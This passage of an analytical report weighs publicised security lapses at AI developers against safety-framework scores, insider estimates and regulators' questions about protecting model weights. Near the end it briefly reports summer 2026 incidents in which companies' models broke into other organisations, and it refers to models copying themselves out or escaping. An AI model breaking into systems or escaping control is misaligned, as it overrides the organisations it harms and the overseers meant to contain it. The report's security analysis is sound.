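| Case | First known failure | Furthest point reported | Who established it | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Not published | Staff discussions of AI designs | Sources of the New York Times | Unknown |
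| LLaMA, 2023 | Recipient presumably passed on the files | Complete weights | Public copies of the files | No |
| Google and Ding, 2022–23 | Employee copied documents | Chip and data-centre designs | Google, prosecutors and a jury | No |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Weak password on an old test account | Executives' email and source code | Microsoft | No, except by guessing a password |
| miqu, 2024 | Customer's employee posted the file | Complete weights, compressed | Mistral's chief executive | No |
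| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Not published | Possibly customers' secrets | Hugging Face | Unknown |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, 2026 | Badly isolated test environment | Internal datasets and credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face | No |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Misused credentials of unknown origin | Unfinished weights, by Bloomberg's account | Fireworks and its investigators | Unknown |
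| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Breach at a cloud provider, cause unpublished | Development machines and customer data | Fireworks | Unknown |

None of the nine cases is known to have begun with a lapse that an outsider could have seen. Five began with another kind of failure, and how the other four began is unknown. If all four began with published keys or open databases, the share of cases that began with a visible lapse would be 44 per cent. Counting Microsoft's guessable password as a visible lapse would raise the possible range from 0–44 per cent to 11–56 per cent.

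Even the five cases with known causes prove little, although none began with a visible lapse. If 30 per cent of all such incidents began with a visible lapse, a run of five without one would still occur about one time in six. If the share were 45 per cent, it would occur about one time in 20. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the five cases therefore rule out only a share of about half or more, and only if they are a fair sample.

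The incidents with known causes are not a fair sample. A company can easily learn the cause when it handed over the file itself or when the thief was an employee. The cause is hardest to establish, and perhaps most embarrassing to publish, when an unknown outsider got in, which is also when a leaked key or an open database would matter most. Of the five intrusions by human outsiders, only Microsoft's has a published starting point, and that intrusion did not involve weights.

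The count also considers lapses only as a way in for attackers. To test whether they are also a sign of a company's security culture, we would need to check whether the victims had worse public records beforehand than similar companies that lost nothing. OpenAI's forum intrusion and its chat-history bug both date from early 2023, which looks suggestive, but a victim's record can include a lapse by chance. If 60 per cent of AI companies have leaked a secret, roughly the rate Wiz found, chance alone would give any three victims a past leak each about one time in five.

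## Direct evidence about weight protection, compared with the record of lapses

Known thefts and intrusions are too few and too poorly explained to show which AI developers protect their weights well. Some people have tried to assess weight protection directly, using experience inside a company, developers' written plans or industry-wide scorecards. If their assessments ranked the developers, observers could check whether the companies with the most lapses rank lowest.

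### A former insider's estimate

Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then became head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, his "informed guess" was that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. He thought they were fairly safe from opportunists, not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, and not safe from even a moderate effort by a state. He expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets.

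Ladish's estimate does not depend on published lapses, so it is a useful check on them. But it is not fully independent of RAND's work, since he said RAND's researchers had strongly influenced his thinking. His inside knowledge was also old. In 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team, and by the time of the talk a few dozen people there did that work. He suspected that security varied quite a bit between companies but did not say which were better.

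He attributed the shortfall to economic incentives. Weights are valuable, so a company has good commercial reasons to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4. He guessed that SL5 might cost a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent this much while its competitors did not would fall behind. Developers with few lapses face the same incentive as those with many, so this argument gives no reason to expect lapses to predict which developers better protect their weights against the strongest attackers.

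Ladish also thought it "quite difficult" for a developer to isolate its systems so that a flaw in one doesn't affect the rest. His example was the theft of designs for the American F-35 fighter. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others.

### What developers promise in writing

Several developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks from their models, including theft. Zach Stein-Perlman compared the security plans of three developers for his project AI Lab Watch and concluded that the developers aimed for SL3 or SL4 at most, even for very powerful models.

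- Google DeepMind recommended levels roughly equal to RAND's SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that do AI research almost without people. It repeatedly described these as recommendations, and gave few details.
- OpenAI had a "High" security standard that did not say which attackers it was meant to stop. To AI Lab Watch its themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better.
- Anthropic said it had put its ASL-3 standard in place, which excludes the most capable states and many insiders.

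AI Lab Watch objected most to Anthropic's exception for insiders. It argued that many outsiders can hack an employee's account or laptop, so a company that cannot stop its own employees cannot stop those outsiders either. Anthropic's physical keys and second approvals partly address this objection. AI Lab Watch also claimed that Anthropic had added the exception at the last minute, and guessed that it did so because it could not otherwise meet its own standard.

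All three frameworks also left the company room to do less if competitors did less. These policies date from 2025 and the companies have since revised them, so the details may no longer hold. A footnote in AI Lab Watch's analysis makes a more lasting point, that a company cannot demonstrate its security level to outsiders even if it wants to. This helps explain why people look to lapses as evidence.

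In a broader review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

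The review includes protection against theft under "containment", which it defines as information security controls that stop people from stealing a model or stop the model from copying itself out. Containment is one of three kinds of protection in the review's risk treatment section, where the median score was 21 per cent. The ideal framework would set measurable pairs of thresholds in advance. For example, when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, the company must pause unless it has already reached a given level of security.

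Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have written. A developer could therefore earn credit for containment by making a precise promise and then store its weights carelessly, while one that guards its weights well but says little about it could score close to zero. The reviewers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit, and publish a reason for every score, so readers can check their judgements about the documents but not what the companies do.

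### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade each company in the domains they knew. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

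None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute lists this as a limitation, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting them. The institute does examine how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company could test carefully whether its model helps hackers and still leave the weights easy to steal.

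The closest indicator is "risk treatment", one of four in the domain on safety frameworks. It covers three kinds of protection, one of which is containment. The reviewers could weight indicators as they liked, but with equal weights throughout, containment would account for 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3, or about 1.4 per cent, of the overall score, and that share would reflect only the written plan. Replacing the worst possible containment plan with a perfect one would then add about 0.06 points, compared with a gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two.

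None of the institute's indicators is specifically about leaks. One covers publicly reported safety incidents involving a company's AI products that caused or could cause serious harm, and another covers user privacy. An open database of users' conversations might affect a company's privacy grade. The publication of Claude Code's source code happened two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but it exposed no customer data, so it fits neither indicator well. The indicator on rewards for reporting flaws covers the behaviour of models, not security flaws in websites.

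The index seems to measure openness. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the ranking. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the index's indicators and lets a company supply evidence in its own favour. The institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

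Anthropic comes first both here and in SaferAI's review, but the two results are not independent. For the safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and received the evidence SaferAI had collected, though the institute's reviewers did their own scoring.

### What officials have asked

Governments can demand information that researchers cannot. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the models and the hardware they run on against cyber threats. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not automatically exempt its developer. A voluntary EU code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, gives more detail. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, its measures against unauthorised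 access include multifactor login and limits on sharing accounts and devices. These particular measures are basic, and multifactor login belongs to SL1 on RAND's scale.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions were mainly about how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model.

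The security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not at first say which. Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the security measures of more than 30 companies, but Euractiv and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* both link that number to requests about copyright and training data. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified two recipients of the security questions, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. It connects the requests with incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into other organisations, so the answers may be more about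 models escaping than about outsiders stealing weights.

A company that sends the AI Office a misleading answer risks a fine, and Mondaq notes that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Inadequate safeguards can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies therefore have more reason to be accurate with the office than when they reassure journalists after a leak. But the answers go to the AI Office rather than the public, so the office may learn which of two developers protects its weights better while everyone else still has to guess from lapses.

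In April 2026, American senators sent more specific questions in identical letters to nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, requesting answers by 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators asked how companies vet staff with privileged access and watch for insider threats. They also asked how many Chinese nationals could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and how that number had changed. The number of people with access matters a lot, as Nevo's example of 50 employees showed. But a count limited to one nationality leaves out most of the people who could leak the weights or whose accounts a hacker could take over.

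California relies more on publication. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers can lower their risk of fines by promising less, so the law could discourage precise promises about protecting weights.

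California may adopt more safeguards. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend some, and Anthropic and OpenAI sent him proposals, described in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic wants independent evaluators to have access to internal information and to check developers' safety claims, with published results. A state-run fund would pay the evaluators so that they don't depend on the companies they check. OpenAI wants a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own rules, separate from technical checks of whether its safeguards work.

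That distinction matters for weights because a company can fully comply with a weak rule. If a company follows a rule that two employees must approve every request to open the weights, an audit would confirm its compliance, but a technical check might find a way to open them without approval. As described, neither proposal singles out weight security, but an evaluator with that access could examine it. Newsom's order did not itself create any binding requirements.

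### The two records side by side

The table lists developers' index scores, their written plans for protecting weights, and the application-layer lapses that reporters and researchers have publicly linked to them. The count of lapses is rough. It leaves out failures in test environments and treats all the flaws in DeepSeek's apps as one lapse.

| Company | Index score | Written plan for weights | Publicised lapses |
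|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Stop most attackers, but not the most capable states or many insiders | 3: source code twice, website files |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | A standard that does not name the attackers | 2: chat-history bug, Mac app |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | 1: Google's internal documentation |
| Meta | 1.32 | Has a framework | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No full framework | 0 |
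| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No full framework | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Has a framework | 2: two leaked keys |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No full framework | 2: open database, app flaws |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No full framework | 0 |

The weight-protection scores match the record of lapses for DeepSeek and xAI, which have failing grades and well-known lapses. The two differ most for Anthropic, which has the best score but the most lapses, including two exposures within a week, and for Mistral, which has the worst score but no lapses in this count. A customer's employee leaked Mistral's model, but that was not an application-layer lapse.

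Edwards and colleagues used a rank correlation for network errors and infections. This measure can also be negative, down to −1 if one ranking reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. With nine companies this becomes 1 − Σ*d*²/120. At the usual 5 per cent level, the result must be about 0.7 or more, or −0.7 or less, to be distinguishable from chance. To reach 0.7, the squared differences can add up to no more than 36, so a typical company's two ranks can differ by at most about two places.

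Anthropic alone makes that impossible. It is first on the index and last when the companies are ranked from fewest lapses to most, and this eight-place difference adds 64 to the sum of squared rank differences. Even if the other eight companies were in the same order in both rankings, the correlation could not exceed 0.4.

The actual correlation, allowing for ties, is about −0.4, so companies with better grades tended to have more publicised lapses. Leaving out the xAI key that a government employee published, or counting the tokens that Lasso found for Meta's Llama 2 project, changes the correlation by less than 0.1. None of these figures is distinguishable from chance, so they don't establish that lapses are a good sign.

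The negative figure could also plausibly reflect differences in openness rather than security. A more open company gives leak hunters more to search and the index's reviewers more to credit. Anthropic's openness could therefore have raised both its grade and its count of known lapses, while almost nobody outside Z.ai may have looked for exposed databases there.

Nine companies are also far too few to detect a link as weak as one could reasonably expect. Suppose that better weight protection has a correlation of 0.5 with better grades and 0.4 with fewer lapses, and that nothing else connects grades and lapses. The correlation between better grades and fewer lapses would then be only 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Researchers would need nearly 200 companies, more than the number of frontier developers, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

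### Why a general grade is a poor stand-in

The main problem is that the index grades something other than weight protection, and a larger sample would not fix that. Its indicators include watermarks on AI output, protection for whistleblowers and sales to armed forces. Anthropic could raise its score by giving up military contracts without changing who can access its weights. A company's average can also hide its worst area, as BP's combined refinery figures did. The index gives each company a single grade, although DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models and Anthropic applies its stricter security rules only to some of its own.

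The Future of Life Institute also warns that its reliance on documents may undervalue safety culture. The argument from lapses depends on culture, so a mismatch between grades and lapses is weak evidence against that argument. A developer might write an excellent framework and still let staff skip release checks.

Comparing lapses with the companies' written plans for protecting weights is more relevant, but it covers only three companies because AI Lab Watch described no others in detail. Google DeepMind named the highest security level and had the fewest lapses of the three. OpenAI had the vaguest plan but fewer lapses than Anthropic. Three companies can be ranked in only six orders, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

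The clearest disagreement is about weak attackers. Ladish thought that most developers were fairly safe from opportunists. But if the Hugging Face token that Wiz later found in public code allowed downloads, the private models it gave access to were protected below SL2, however well the company protected its other models. Wiz did not name the company, so it is impossible to tell whether Ladish had it in mind or what grade it has.
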